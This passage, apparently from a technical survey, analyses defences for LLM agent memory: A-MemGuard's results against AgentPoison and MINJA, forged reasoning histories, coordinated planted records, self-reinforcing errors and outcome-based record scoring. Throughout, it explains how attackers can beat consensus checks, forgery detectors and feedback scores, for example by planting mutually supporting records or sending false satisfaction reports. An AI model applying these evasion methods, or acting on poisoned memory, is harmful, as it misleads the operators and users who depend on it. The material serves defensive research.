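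In the main experiments, a language model reads all the paths, writes a consensus plan, and compares each path with that plan, giving a yes-or-no answer instead of using a numerical threshold. Wei and colleagues also tried two numerical versions, but both were hard to tune. One measured each path's distance from the group average, and at its best setting 72.3% of attacks still succeeded end to end. The other looked for paths outside any cluster. Its strictest setting cut attack success to 19.1%, but accuracy on normal tasks was only 42.1%.

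#### Results by stage

The hardest test used EHRAgent, an agent that answers questions from electronic health records. The attack was AgentPoison, which needs direct access to memory. The team combined two models with two retrieval methods, DPR and REALM. Each cell below shows the figure without the defence, then with it.

| Configuration | Attack success at retrieval | Attack success in the agent's reasoning | Attack success end to end | Accuracy on normal tasks |
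|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, DPR | 100% → 2.13% | 87.23% → 6.38% | 100% → 36.17% | 83.0% → 71.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DPR | 100% → 2.12% | 51.06% → 12.76% | 100% → 36.17% | 62.5% → 63.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, REALM | 100% → 2.13% | 91.49% → 10.64% | 100% → 12.77% | 76.6% → 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, REALM | 100% → 0% | 8.51% → 6.38% | 100% → 6.38% | 48.9% → 39.2% |

*A-MemGuard*, as presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, claims in its abstract to cut attack success by over 95%. The 2025 version's retrieval figures support that claim, but its end-to-end figures show reductions of between 64% and 94%. The end-to-end figures matter more to an operator because they reflect what the agent finally did.

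It is not clear why so many attacks still succeeded when almost no harmful records got through. The end-to-end measure may also count wrong results that had other causes. In the undefended Llama and REALM configuration, the attack appeared in the agent's reasoning only 8.51% of the time, yet the end-to-end figure was 100%. The test may also have been small, since the attack figures with the defence all match fractions of 47. If there were 47 tasks, 36.17% would be 17 of them and 2.13% would be one.

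Content screening did worse against the same attack. When a language model inspected the retrieved text and removed suspicious parts, the attack's end-to-end success rate was 100% in three configurations and 72.34% in the fourth.

The improvement was smaller on StrategyQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The end-to-end attack success rate fell from 36.00% to 23.25% with GPT-4o-mini and DPR, and only from 48.14% to 42.85% with Llama and DPR. With REALM, it fell by about 36% for both models.

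The team also tested the defence against MINJA, the attack through ordinary requests. On questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the defence cut the average attack success rate from 66.7% to 25.6% with GPT-4o-mini. With Llama, the rate fell to 23.3%. The published table gives the undefended Llama figure as 66.3%, but the differences listed beside it imply 63.3%. None of the other defences brought the rate below 56%.

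#### How many records to compare

The team varied the number of records retrieved for EHRAgent with Llama and DPR:

| Records retrieved | Attack success end to end | Accuracy on normal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42.13% | 46.80% |
| 4 | 36.17% | 63.82% |
| 6 | 27.65% | 64.81% |
| 8 | 4.25% | 65.95% |

With only two records, there is no majority to settle a disagreement. Retrieving more helps if the attacker has planted only a few, because most of the additional records will be sound. Wei and colleagues assume such an attacker, so the table does not show that eight records would be enough against someone who plants more.

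Retrieving more lessons helped only up to a point. Using six instead of four cut end-to-end attack success from 36.17% to 12.76% and left accuracy nearly unchanged at 61.70%. With eight, attack success rose to 17.02% and accuracy fell to 46.80%. The team suggests that too many lessons distract the agent.

Wei and colleagues argue that the method works because harmful records lead to visibly different reasoning. They extracted relations between entities from harmless and harmful agent interactions and found that, on average, less than 1% of the relations appeared in both. This is weak evidence without a comparison with the overlap among harmless interactions, because two harmless interactions about different customers might also share few relations.

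#### The cost in accuracy

The team describes the loss on normal tasks as minimal in its abstract, but the EHRAgent results varied. Accuracy fell by 11.7 points with GPT-4o-mini and DPR and by 9.7 points with Llama and REALM, while the other two configurations changed by less than two points. On StrategyQA, accuracy rose in three configurations and fell in one. The defence kept more accuracy than the other defences in the comparison, but a hospital or a shop would still have to decide whether it can accept the loss.

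Any method that removes unusual records will probably remove some correct ones, because a correct exception, such as a longer refund period for a recalled product, also leads to a different conclusion from the ordinary cases around it. All the figures above come from the team that built A-MemGuard, though other teams have since tested it.

### Choosing a check

The checks need different comparison material and place their costs at different points.

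| Check | Compares a record with | When | Model calls | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support scores | The source passage, or related memory | Before saving | 5 per fact, or 1 in the fast version | Facts from documents and tool results |
| Word-and-address check | Trusted records already in memory | Before saving | None | Direct overwrites of addresses and similar details |
| A-MemGuard | The conclusions that other retrieved records lead to | Before acting | At least 9 per request with four records | Past task runs that bear on the same decision |

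The count of nine calls for A-MemGuard assumes one for each of the four paths, one for the consensus plan and four for the comparisons. Eight records would take 17 calls. After these calls, the agent still has to write its own plan and perhaps revise it. In the EHRAgent test, the defence raised the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) from about 3,600 to 7,800.

Checking facts when the agent writes them takes more calls as it stores more facts, while checking them at retrieval takes more calls as it handles more requests. An agent that saves 1,000 facts and answers 10,000 requests a day would need 5,000 calls a day to compute support scores at writing and at least 90,000 to run A-MemGuard at retrieval. An operator could limit A-MemGuard to requests that end in a payment, a deletion or a message to someone outside the company.

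Checking a record when it is written can't catch one that becomes false later, for example because the company shortens its refund limit. Finding that error requires comparing the record with the current policy page again. An operator can also search the whole store for conflicts after a failure, as MemAudit does with a graph of contradictions between records.

The type of store matters most for A-MemGuard. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, object that it can't be applied to memory that stores facts, because such records offer no comparable reasoning paths. They didn't test this claim, and taken literally it is too strong. A-MemGuard has the model infer a response from the request and one record, and that record can be a bare fact. For a refund request on day 42, the model can infer approval from "The refund window is 45 days" just as it can from a past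 approval.

The objection does apply when a store keeps only one record for each fact. A request for a refund might then retrieve the refund limit, the customer's address, their preferred language and the date of their last order. These records cover different facts, so their paths give no consensus on whether to pay, and retrieving more of them wouldn't help. The agent could instead compare the stored refund limit with the current policy page before it pays, which takes one comparison and doesn't depend on the rest of memory.

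## When most of the relevant records are wrong

A-MemGuard removes the records that lead to a different conclusion from the rest, so it works only if the rest are right. Any check based on agreement assumes that most of the records it compares are right and that an error in one doesn't make the same error in another more likely.

### The assumption in numbers

Suppose an agent draws five records at random from a large store and follows the majority. If a share $p$ of the store is corrupted, the chance that at least three of the five are corrupted is

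$$P = \sum_{j=3}^{5}\binom{5}{j}\,p^{j}(1-p)^{5-j}$$

If five relevant records are corrupted independently, the probability that most of them are wrong is about 6% at a contamination ratio of 20% and 32% at 40%. But if all five are copies of one original, they are either all right or all wrong, and comparing them is no better than reading one.

| Contamination ratio | Majority corrupted, independent records | Majority corrupted, five copies of one record |
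|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.008% | 2% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 10% |
| 20% | 5.8% | 20% |
| 40% | 31.7% | 40% |

The calculation also assumes that corrupted records agree with each other. If three of them give refund limits of 45, 60 and 90 days, two sound records that both give 30 days still form the largest group. Sound answers can also split the vote if their wording differs. *SMSR* (2026) describes a defence that answers a question repeatedly with parts of memory removed, then takes a vote. In one small test, the attack succeeded 93.3% of the time when the vote counted identical strings and 13.3% when it counted verdicts from the same runs. An agreement check should therefore compare what the answers mean.

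The figures also apply only to random draws. If three of 10,000 records (0.03%) give the false 45-day limit, a random draw of five would include all three about six times in 100 billion. An agent that retrieves the five records closest to a question about refunds could easily fetch all three, which would make up 60% of the retrieved set.

### Planted records that support each other

An attacker who expects the agent to check whether its records agree can plant records that agree with each other. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack that forges an agent's records of its own past reasoning. The forged records describe a safety step, such as validating patient data before an import, as already carried out by another part of the system. Later forgeries cite earlier ones as precedent. The attack requires write access to the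 agent's memory, for example through a compromised plugin.

The team ran 50 trials for each combination of agent and defence. It counted an attack as successful only if the agent acted safely with an empty memory and did what the attacker wanted after the attack. The figures below are for GPT-4o-mini.

| Agent | No defence | A-MemGuard, rule-based version | A-MemGuard, model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
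| Health records | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Question answering | 52% | 46% | Not reported |
| Online shopping | 48% | 38% | Not reported |

GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B gave the same results on health records. In the other two tasks, the defence prevented three and five successes out of 50, differences small enough to be due to chance.

The attack was weaker in those tasks even without a defence. The health-records agent chose whether to import the data directly, and its prompt contained nothing that contradicted the forged history. The question-answering agent could see two retrieved passages, and the shopping agent three product listings. Karamchandani and colleagues attribute the difference to this competing evidence, although the tasks also differed in other ways.

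The test may have been harder on A-MemGuard than ordinary use would be. The comparison runs used an empty memory, so there may have been few sound records alongside the forged ones. The team also describes A-MemGuard as comparing new entries with clusters of older ones, whereas Wei and colleagues' main version compares the conclusions that retrieved records lead to. The experiment therefore shows what happens once forged records dominate, but not how often an attacker could make them dominate in a busy store.

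The team's own defence looks for signs of forgery in the text of the records. It cut the attack success rate to 0% on health records and shopping and 6% on question answering, and it rejected none of 326 harmless records. But several of the signs are phrases taken from the attack's templates. The defence gave no significant protection in a preliminary test against an attacker who knew the signs and reworded the records.

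The defence treats a record as suspicious if it cites more past runs than memory contains, a sign that does not depend on the record's style. An attacker can get around this check by planting enough records to match the claimed number. A count of runs taken from the harness's log would be harder to fake, provided the attacker cannot write to the log.

*MemIncept*, presented at ICML 2026, describes a set of harmless-looking requests that leave records in an agent's memory. An automated search chooses requests whose records together push the agent towards the attacker's goal. It also chooses requests that resemble what other users are likely to ask, so the agent retrieves the records when it handles similar requests from those users. According to the abstract, the set works much better than single planted records and is hard for filters or human reviewers to flag.

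Unlike the forged histories, which outnumber sound records, these cooperating records may get past an agreement check by not contradicting anything. If each one moves the agent slightly in the same direction, no record stands out. This is an inference from the design, since the abstract mentions filters and human inspection but not a test against A-MemGuard. It fits the results of Gao and colleagues, whose consistency check missed more attacks when the harm came from a combination of records.

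### The agent's own repeated errors

A false majority can also develop without an attacker. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen and colleagues studied an agent that repeatedly answers a question from memory. The question concerned an invented fact, such as a company's revenue, and the false version differed from the true one by a single digit. The store began with ten records. At each of 150 steps, the agent drew eight records at random, answered the question and saved its answer as a new record.

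The store was append-only, so the agent could add records but never remove them. If the store starts with one true record and nine false ones, and every answer added later is false, it ends with 159 false records out of 160, or 99.4%. The false share can't go higher because the true record stays.

The team measured how readily each model repeats what it retrieves. The copy function $\gamma(\varphi)$ is the probability that the model gives a false answer when a fraction $\varphi$ of the retrieved records are false. If $f$ is the false share of the store and $n$ is the number of records, the average change per step is approximately

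$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eff}}(f) - f}{n}$$

where $\gamma_{\text{eff}}(f)$ is the copy function averaged over the possible draws. The false share tends to rise if the model gives false answers more often than the store's current share, and to fall if it gives them less often.

The runs behind this average split into two main groups. Of the 220 runs that started with 90% of records false, 39 ended mostly clean, with at most 31% false. Another 173 ended captured, with at least 51% false and an average of 95%. The other eight fell in between. The runs covered five models but only 44 topics, so they provide less evidence than 220 independent runs would.

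Two runs of Gemma 3 27B show how the split arises. In both, seven of the first eight retrieved records were false. In one run the model answered correctly, and after 150 steps only 6.9% of the store was false. In the other it copied the false value, and the false share of the store ended at its ceiling of 99.4%.

Copying alone nearly reproduced these results. When the team replaced each model with a simple rule that copied at the model's measured rate, the simulated share of captured runs came within nine percentage points of the actual share for all five models. More capable models were not safer. In a smaller test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended up captured on all 20 topics and GPT-4o on 14.

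A store can be captured even when most of its records are correct at the start. With Gemma, this happened in 10 of 20 runs that began with one false record in ten.

#### When a consistency check protects the error

The team then added a consistency gate, which saved an answer only if it agreed with the majority of the retrieved records. The gate helped or made no difference for each of the five models when the store started with one false record in ten, but it helped none of them when the store started with nine in ten. On seven further topics, three models had averaged 73%, 75% and 93% false without the gate. With it, all three ended just above 99.3%.

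Without the gate, the models could sometimes recover by giving the correct answer and saving it. The gate blocked those corrections because they disagreed with the false majority. It also removed the differences between models, since a model that was better at recovering could no longer save its correct answers.

This gate is simpler than *ConsistencyGate*, and Chen and colleagues don't claim that their result carries over to more elaborate gates. The risk seems greatest when a gate takes its supporting passage from memory instead of the original message or document. If most of the relevant memory is false, the passage will probably support the false version.

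Repeating a question can show that memory contains a conflict, even when most of its records are false. In a separate test, the team built stores that were 90% false and asked four models each question eight times, drawing records at random each time. The answers disagreed for between 63% and 75% of the questions. An operator could take such disagreement as a reason to check the fact elsewhere. Repetition becomes less reliable as the share of false records grows. With one true record left among 160, the eight draws would include it in only about a third of such tests.

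#### Random draws and similarity search

These results apply to records drawn at random. A further test with two models compared random draws with a search that ranks records by their similarity to the question. When 10% of the records were false at the start, switching from random draws to the search lowered the share of captured runs from 53% to 3%. When 90% were false, it raised the share from 93% to 100%.

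In a preliminary check, the search returned the same eight records at each of 59 consecutive steps. New answers were therefore unlikely to influence later ones, and the store kept favoring whichever figure it had favored at the start. The similarity scores also did not help identify the true record, because the question "What is the company's revenue?" matches the true and false figures equally well, so similarity search does not protect against false records if it keeps returning them.

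### True updates that look like errors

Sometimes the record that disagrees with the others is the only correct one. Suppose a company shortens its refund window from 30 days to 14. Its agent's memory holds one announcement of the change and dozens of refunds that the agent correctly approved under the old policy, 15 to 30 days after purchase. When a customer requests a refund on day 20, the past refunds all support approving it and the announcement supports refusing it. A check for agreement between records would remove the announcement.

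Agents have trouble with updates even when old records aren't in the majority. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) includes 74 questions for which memory holds one outdated and one current value. With the full memory in its prompt, the model answered 11 correctly (14.9%). Given only the current record, it answered 71 correctly (95.9%). It correctly answered all 26 questions without a conflict in both conditions. The model could use the current value, but usually failed to choose it over the outdated one.

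Sometimes the search misses the updated record, so it can't be compared with older ones. *SAGE* (2026), which describes a memory system that links records in a graph, gives the example of a question about a person's latest health status. Memory held a record of a change from "Excellent" to "Poor", but the search left it out of the top ten and ranked an older change from "Good" to "Excellent" fourth. On one set of 43 questions about updated facts, 36 of the 39 errors occurred because the relevant records weren't in the top ten.

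An agent may notice that a record is outdated and still use it. *STALE* (2026) tested models on 400 scenarios and found that they could recognise an old belief as invalid yet fail to apply the new one. They were especially likely to fail when the question assumed the old fact, as a customer would by asking "How do I use my 30-day refund?" after that policy had changed.

Trusting the newest record can correct old errors that a majority rule would keep because the agent has repeated them, but it also favours recent errors. *FadeMem* (2026) does something close to this. When a language model judges that a new record contradicts an old one, the system weakens the old record, and weakens it more when the age gap is larger. That would help with the announced change to 14 days, but it would also favour a false limit that an attacker planted today or one that a summariser has just garbled.

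Tracking each record's status is safer than relying on either rule. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that defer too much to memory, recommends marking old records as active, replaced, contradicted or historical only. *MoM* (2026) criticises systems that settle conflicts by timestamp because they can't mark a conflict as unresolved or reopen an earlier decision. With these marks, the agent could keep records of its past refunds as history without counting them as evidence of the current limit. Someone still has to establish that the announcement is genuine before it replaces the old rule.

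### Counting independent sources

If ten records come from one false note, they should count as one piece of evidence. Database researchers have worked on the same problem. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) noted that earlier work on combining data often assumed that sources were independent, and called for methods to detect when they weren't.

*Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015) gives an example in which five sources list the employers of five researchers. One source is right about all five. Another makes several mistakes, and two more copy from it. A simple vote across all the sources gets three of the employers wrong.

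Their method detects copying mainly from shared mistakes. Independent sources often agree on true values because there is only one truth to find, but they rarely make the same mistake by chance. Let two sources have accuracies $A_1$ and $A_2$, and suppose each question has $n$ equally likely false answers. If the sources are independent, the chance that they give the same false answer is

$$\frac{(1-A_1)(1-A_2)}{n}$$

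If the second source copies a share $c$ of its values from the first, the chance becomes

$$(1-A_1)\,c + \frac{(1-A_1)(1-A_2)}{n}\,(1-c)$$

If two sources are each 80% accurate, with ten possible false answers and $c = 0.8$, copying raises the chance of a shared false answer from 0.4% to about 16%, a factor of 40. It raises the chance of a shared true answer only from 64% to 77%. A shared mistake is therefore much stronger evidence of copying than a shared correct answer.

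The method then reduces the weight of likely copies. Suppose three refund precedents agree, and each later one was almost certainly copied from all the earlier ones. With the same $c$, the first counts as 1 vote, the second as 0.2 and the third as 0.04. They total 1.24 votes, so two independent records of the correct limit would outweigh them.

A test of this used author lists from 877 online bookstores and 100 books with known authors. A simple vote was right for 71% of the books. Allowing for differences in accuracy between stores raised this to 79%, and allowing for copying instead raised it to 83%. Allowing for both gave 87%, and also allowing for similar spellings gave 89%.

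This method is harder to apply to agent memory. The bookstores listed 28 books each on average, which gave the method repeated chances to spot shared mistakes, but a refund note may contain only one claim. The basic method also assumes that the truth doesn't change, and it models only direct copying. An agent may copy indirectly, by turning a note into a precedent and the precedent into a rule. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) lists indirect copying among the cases that simple models miss.

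The method is also partly circular, because it finds shared mistakes using an estimate of which answers are wrong, and that estimate comes partly from the vote. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava warn that if the first round ignores copying, a heavily copied source can win the vote, and its shared mistakes then look like shared truths. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) argues that inferring dependence from the current estimate of the truth is circular when the dependent group is the majority. It instead infers dependence from provenance or from how often agents give the same answers, whether or not those answers seem true.

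For an agent, the most direct evidence that one record depends on another is a log of which records it read before writing a new one. If the day-40 precedent lists the 45-day note among its inputs, the two should count as one source. *Beyond Memory Majority* (2026) proposes a system that combines such provenance with a learned estimate of dependence. The system groups related records before comparing the evidence, and searches for more if it has too little independent evidence.

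When the links between records are uncertain, an operator can send the case to a person. *When Not to Write Memory* (2026) classifies evidence by whether it comes from a copied source, a shared prompt or tool, or an echo of an earlier claim. In its tests, simply sending every case without independent support to human review worked surprisingly well. That policy requires enough reviewers, and an agent that learns mostly from its own past runs could send them a large share of its new records.

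Sources that appear independent can agree on a false claim. Two teams can separately misread an ambiguous policy, and an attacker can use two accounts that appear unrelated. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) found that whether a claim entered memory depended more on the form of its second source than on whether it was true, even with perfect information about copying. Counting sources reduces the effect of repetition, but it can still fail when a second source supports a false claim.

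### Checking outside memory

Checking a record against a source outside memory can work even if every relevant record is wrong. The agent can compare a refund limit with the policy page, a price with the shop's live listing, or a claim that data passed validation with the validation system's log.

*Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) applies this idea to forged reasoning by checking what happened. It groups A-MemGuard with MemAudit as defences that look for unusual records, and argues that an attacker can defeat them by planting so many similar records that they become the norm. A digital signature doesn't solve the problem either, since it proves which component wrote a record but not that the record is true. If an attacker takes over a plugin that is allowed to write to memory, the plugin's false records will carry valid signatures.

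This remedy requires a source that is correct, up to date and outside the agent's control. If the agent also writes the company wiki, the wiki may repeat the error in the agent's memory. The operator must also decide which source has authority over each kind of fact. A policy page can settle the refund limit, but no such page exists for a lesson like "customers respond better to short replies". The agent may have to rely on outcomes to check claims of that kind.

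### Checking early

Outside checks take time and money, so it matters when an operator makes them. Chen and colleagues compared three ways to add the same number of verified true records during a 150-step run, starting with a store in which 90% of the records were false. When no verified records were added, 47% of 15 runs ended captured.

| Verified records | Added at the start | Spread evenly | Added at the end |
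|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 20% | 33% | 40% |
| 45 | 7% | 20% | 47% |

Adding 45 verified records at the end did no measurable good in this test. In a larger test, with 220 runs for each schedule, the schedules ranked in the same order but differed less. The average false share was 59% of the highest possible level when the 45 verified records came first, 67% when they were spread out and 77% when they came last.

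Dilution is part of the reason. Adding 15 true records to a store of ten records, nine of them false, lowers the false share to 36%. If the agent first adds 150 false records, the same 15 true ones lower it only to 91%. Early true records also make the agent more likely to retrieve the right answer and save it again. The team couldn't fully explain why the outcome settled so soon, but in 12 of the first 15 runs, the direction of change after two steps predicted the outcome.

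An operator with a limited budget could therefore verify the first few records on each topic before the agent builds on them. This requires a way to recognise a new topic and a trusted source to check the records against. Early verification doesn't protect against an attacker who arrives later, and the experiment tested it only with random retrieval and a store that never deletes anything. The operator would also need to check again when the facts change, as with the move to a 14-day limit.

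## Scoring records by the results they lead to

Where no outside source can confirm a record, an operator can judge it by what happens when the agent uses it. The usual method is to keep a running score for each record:

1. The harness logs which records the agent retrieved for a task.
2. When the result arrives, the harness credits those records for a success or debits them for a failure.
3. It updates each record's score.
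4. If a score falls below a threshold after enough uses, the operator reviews the record, or the system stops retrieving it or deletes it.

Simsek (2026), in *When to Forget*, proposes a simple version with two counters per record. If $h$ is the number of successes and $f$ the number of failures among the tasks for which the agent retrieved record $m$, the score is

$$\text{MW}(m) = \frac{h}{h+f}$$

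A new record starts at 0.5, and a single success raises its plain score to 1. Simsek therefore also tests a smoothed version, $(h+1)/(h+f+2)$, which changes more slowly at first. If the agent has used the 45-day note for ten refunds and finance has reversed four of them, the plain score is 0.6 and the smoothed score is 0.58. When the agent retrieves several records for one task, the basic method splits the credit or blame equally among them.

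It is important to keep both counters because 8 successes in 10 uses and 80 in 100 give the same score, but the second is based on much more evidence. In one experiment, Simsek does not classify a record until it has been retrieved ten times. The record is then classified as high-value if its score is above 0.60, low-value if it is below 0.40, and mixed if it is in between.

Simsek tested the scores in a simulation with 100 records of known quality. For each task the agent drew eight records at random, and its chance of success was their average quality plus some noise. The rank correlation between the scores and the true quality (1 would be a perfect ordering) was 0.66 after 2,000 tasks and 0.89 after 10,000, when the agent had used each record about 800 times. These were ideal conditions, with random retrieval and a reliable result for every task.

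### Where the results come from

| Signal | In the refund case | How it can err |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic test | A script compares the refund with the policy | It checks only what its author thought of |
| Tool error | The payment system rejects the refund | A valid payment to the wrong person raises no error |
| User reaction | The customer thanks the agent or complains | The customer may profit from the mistake, and many never respond |
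| Model as judge | A language model rates the finished session | It may lack the facts or share the agent's false belief |
| Agent's own completion signal | The agent marks the refund as done | It shows that the agent finished, not that it was right |
| Later review | Finance reverses the refund | It arrives late, and only for cases that someone reviews |

Whether scoring helps can depend on the signal used. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues applied the same deletion rule with good and poor signals and got opposite results on two of three agents.

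### Agents copy their precedents

The team studied EHRAgent, the health-records agent from the A-MemGuard tests; AgentDriver, which predicts a path for a car; and CIC-IoT Agent, which identifies attacks in network traffic. The agents started with 100 to 180 stored examples and worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks, mostly using GPT-4o-mini.

All three showed what the researchers call experience-following, meaning that the more closely a new request resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. Stored outputs can therefore help or harm later runs, depending on their quality. To see how errors spread, the researchers reran AgentDriver with the same retrieved examples but replaced each path the agent had stored with the correct one. The agent did worse with its own stored paths from the start. The gap widened when the agent saved every run, or every run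 that a language model approved, but closed over time when it saved only runs close to the correct answer.

The team then combined selective saving with deletion based on past results. Once the agent had retrieved a record about five times, they deleted it if the average result of the tasks it was retrieved for was too poor. For EHRAgent, the threshold was an average of 0.7 or lower when the team scored runs against the known answers. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent got right.

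| Policy | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the starting memory unchanged | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Save every run | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Save runs that a model judges good | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| The same, with deletion by the model's verdicts | 32.0 | 34.0 | 53.1 |
| Save runs that match the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |
| The same, with deletion by the known answers | 42.7 | 51.8 | 67.7 |

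Deletion based on known answers raised scores by 3.8 points on EHRAgent, 0.9 on AgentDriver and 4.3 on CIC-IoT Agent. Deletion based on the model's judgments raised the score by 0.7 points on EHRAgent but lowered it by 3.0 on AgentDriver and 7.6 on CIC-IoT Agent. Xiong and colleagues attribute the losses to judges with little specialist knowledge, which sometimes removed useful records.

The known answers stood in for human reviewers, who would be slower and less reliable, so a deployed agent would probably gain less. The deletion rule also removed many records from tasks that looked similar to the new one but needed a different kind of answer. A low-scoring record may therefore be a sound one that the agent keeps using for the wrong tasks, rather than a false one.

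### How many uses a score needs

A sound record will sometimes precede a failure by chance, so a detector has to wait for enough results. Suppose tasks fail 10% of the time with sound records. The operator accepts a one-in-1,000 chance of wrongly flagging a sound record and wants an 80% chance of catching a corrupted one. If $p_0$ is the normal failure rate and $p_1$ the rate with the corrupted record, the number of retrievals needed is approximately

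$$n = \left(\frac{3.09\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

The constants 3.09 and 0.84 correspond to the 0.001 error rate and the 80% chance of detection.

| Corrupted record | Failure rate when retrieved | Retrievals needed |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the risk of failure every time | 40% | About 20 |
| Always causes failure, but acts in only 2% of retrievals | 11.8% | About 4,400 |

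The approximation is rough for small samples, and an exact calculation for the 40% record gives 27 retrievals. The 11.8% failure rate combines a 10% failure rate in 98% of retrievals with certain failure in the other 2%. An attack that activates only on a rare trigger phrase, as AgentPoison does, could produce this pattern. At ten retrievals a day, detecting the record would take more than 14 months, and by then the attack would have been triggered about 89 times.

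The error rate needs to be this strict because a store holds many records. At this rate, testing 1,000 sound records once would produce about one false alarm. Retesting them after every retrieval would give each record many more chances to be flagged by chance, so the operator should either test on a fixed schedule or use a method designed for repeated testing.

Fixed thresholds can miss both of these records no matter how long the operator waits. A record that fails 40% of the time has a long-run score of 0.60, above Simsek's low-value cutoff of 0.40. The triggered record's score would settle at 0.88, so it would count as high-value. Comparing a record with others used on similar tasks is therefore safer than applying one cutoff to the whole store.

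Deleting records sooner leads to more mistakes. Under the five-use rule with a 0.7 threshold, two failures in five uses are enough for deletion. If sound records fail 10% of the time and corrupted ones fail 40% of the time, the rule deletes 66% of the corrupted records and 8% of the sound ones. In a store of 1,000 records, 20 of them corrupted, it would delete about 13 corrupted records and 80 sound ones after each record had been used five times.

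Grouping tasks well can make a rare trigger much easier to find. If the operator looked only at requests containing the trigger phrase, three failures in a row would be enough to detect it, since the chance of that at a 10% failure rate is one in 1,000. But the operator would have to know which phrase to look for. Simsek suggests grouping requests by similarity or by the sequence of tools the agent calls, but checking many groups makes false alarms more likely.

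### Shared blame and hard tasks

If the agent always retrieves the 45-day note together with the correct policy summary, each refund reversal lowers both scores by the same amount. A threshold would then remove both records or neither, and removing both would leave the agent with no refund limit.

Simsek simulated this with two records, one of quality 0.90 and the other 0.05. When the agent always retrieved them together, both scored about 0.49 after 10,000 tasks. When it retrieved the good record alone in 10% of cases, the scores were still close, at 0.496 and 0.490. They differed meaningfully only from about 30%, a figure specific to that simulation. In another test, with real text and similarity search, a useful note about reversing lists in Python and an unhelpful note about list methods both ended with scores of 0.77.

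Good records can get low scores when the agent uses them for hard tasks. In another simulation, 30 specialist records had a quality of 0.85, but the agent retrieved them only for hard tasks. They ranked below much weaker records, and the correlation between scores and true quality was -0.33. Scoring hard tasks separately raised the correlation only to 0.14.

*RegimeCouncil* (2026) addresses task difficulty by comparing the result with memory to the result without memory on the same request:

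$$d = u_{\text{mem}} - u_0$$

$u_{\text{mem}}$ and $u_0$ are the results with and without memory, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the agent fails both times, $d$ is zero and the failure isn't attributed to memory. A version that uses less compute runs each request once but leaves memory out at random, at least 5% of the time. It divides each result by the probability of the choice that produced it, so a success without memory can count up to 20 times. The average is right over many tasks, but a few rare results can change it sharply.

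These comparisons measure the effect of the injected memory as a whole, so they can't separate the effect of the false note from that of the policy summary. That requires removing records one at a time, as in a leave-one-out replay. *MemSifter* (2026), which trains a retrieval model on such differences in task results, notes that testing every position in the retrieved list would take too much computation.

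A language model can divide the credit without further runs. In *CoEvo-Mem* (2026), a model reads each retrieved record, the request, the agent's work and the final reward, then assigns the record a share $u(m)$ between 0 and 1. The system compares the record's current value $Q(m)$ with a new estimate:

$$\delta(m) = R\,u(m) + \gamma\,\hat{Q}(m_{\text{new}}) - Q(m)$$

$R$ is the reward, and $\gamma$ weights the value of any new record the task produced. A positive $\delta$ raises the old record's value, and a negative $\delta$ lowers it. The new record starts with the average value of the records it was derived from. In the refund case, the day-40 precedent would inherit the 45-day note's high value before anyone had checked either record.

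*MemQ* (2026) follows provenance links to pass credit from a record back to the earlier records that helped create it. The effect depends on the number of links between them. This could help if the agent stops retrieving the 45-day note and relies on precedents based on it, because a reversed refund would still count against the note. But the method needs a complete record of what the agent read before each write.

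### Late results and changed facts

In the refund example, finance takes 12 days to reverse a payment. If the agent wrongly approves five refunds a day and counts each customer's thanks as a success, the note will have 60 successes and no failures by the time the first reversal arrives. If later failures are only added to that total, it will take 90 failures to bring the score down to 0.40. The harness should keep recent results as provisional and replace the original success with a failure when a reversal arrives. When a correction or complaint arrives late, RegimeCouncil generates an answer without memory in the background and judges that answer and the original against the feedback, so the user doesn't have to wait.

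Unknown results should be recorded as missing. If finance reviews a random tenth of refunds, the agent needs about 270 retrievals to collect the 27 reviewed results that the earlier example requires. Counting the other 243 as successes would hide most of the failures.

Old successes also make a record's score slower to fall when a fact changes. One of Simsek's test records, a statement about Czechoslovakia, was correct for the first 100 tasks and wrong afterwards. Its score was about 0.97 at the change, fell below 0.40 around task 300 and reached 0.17 by task 3,000. A longer history would slow the fall further. For example, a record with 80 successes and 20 failures would reach 0.40 only after 100 consecutive failures.

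A moving average gives recent results more weight:

$$s_{\text{new}} = \delta\, s_{\text{old}} + (1-\delta)\,y$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and $\delta$ is now the weight on the old score. With $\delta = 0.9$, seven consecutive failures lower a record's score from 0.8 to below 0.40. The score also becomes noisier, because older evidence soon has very little weight.

### Harm that counts as success

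Some harmful records produce results that look good. An email agent that copies an attacker on a report still delivers the report, and the user has no reason to complain. If tasks with the corrupted record fail at the same rate as others, $p_1$ equals $p_0$ and no number of retrievals will reveal the corruption. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) warns that the agent can then store the harmful action as a successful precedent. The outcome signal therefore has to measure the harm itself, for instance by checking whether every recipient was on an approved list.

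Attackers can also supply the feedback. If a corrupted record leads to failure 40% of the time, an attacker who adds three false successes for every genuine result lowers its apparent failure rate to the normal 10%. The attacker can do this without access to the score, by submitting requests that retrieve the record and then reporting satisfaction.

False complaints can remove sound records in the same way. A record with nine successes in ten uses falls below 0.40 after 13 complaints, and under the five-use rule, two complaints among the first five uses are enough. If false complaints remove the correct refund policy, no record is left to contradict the false precedents.

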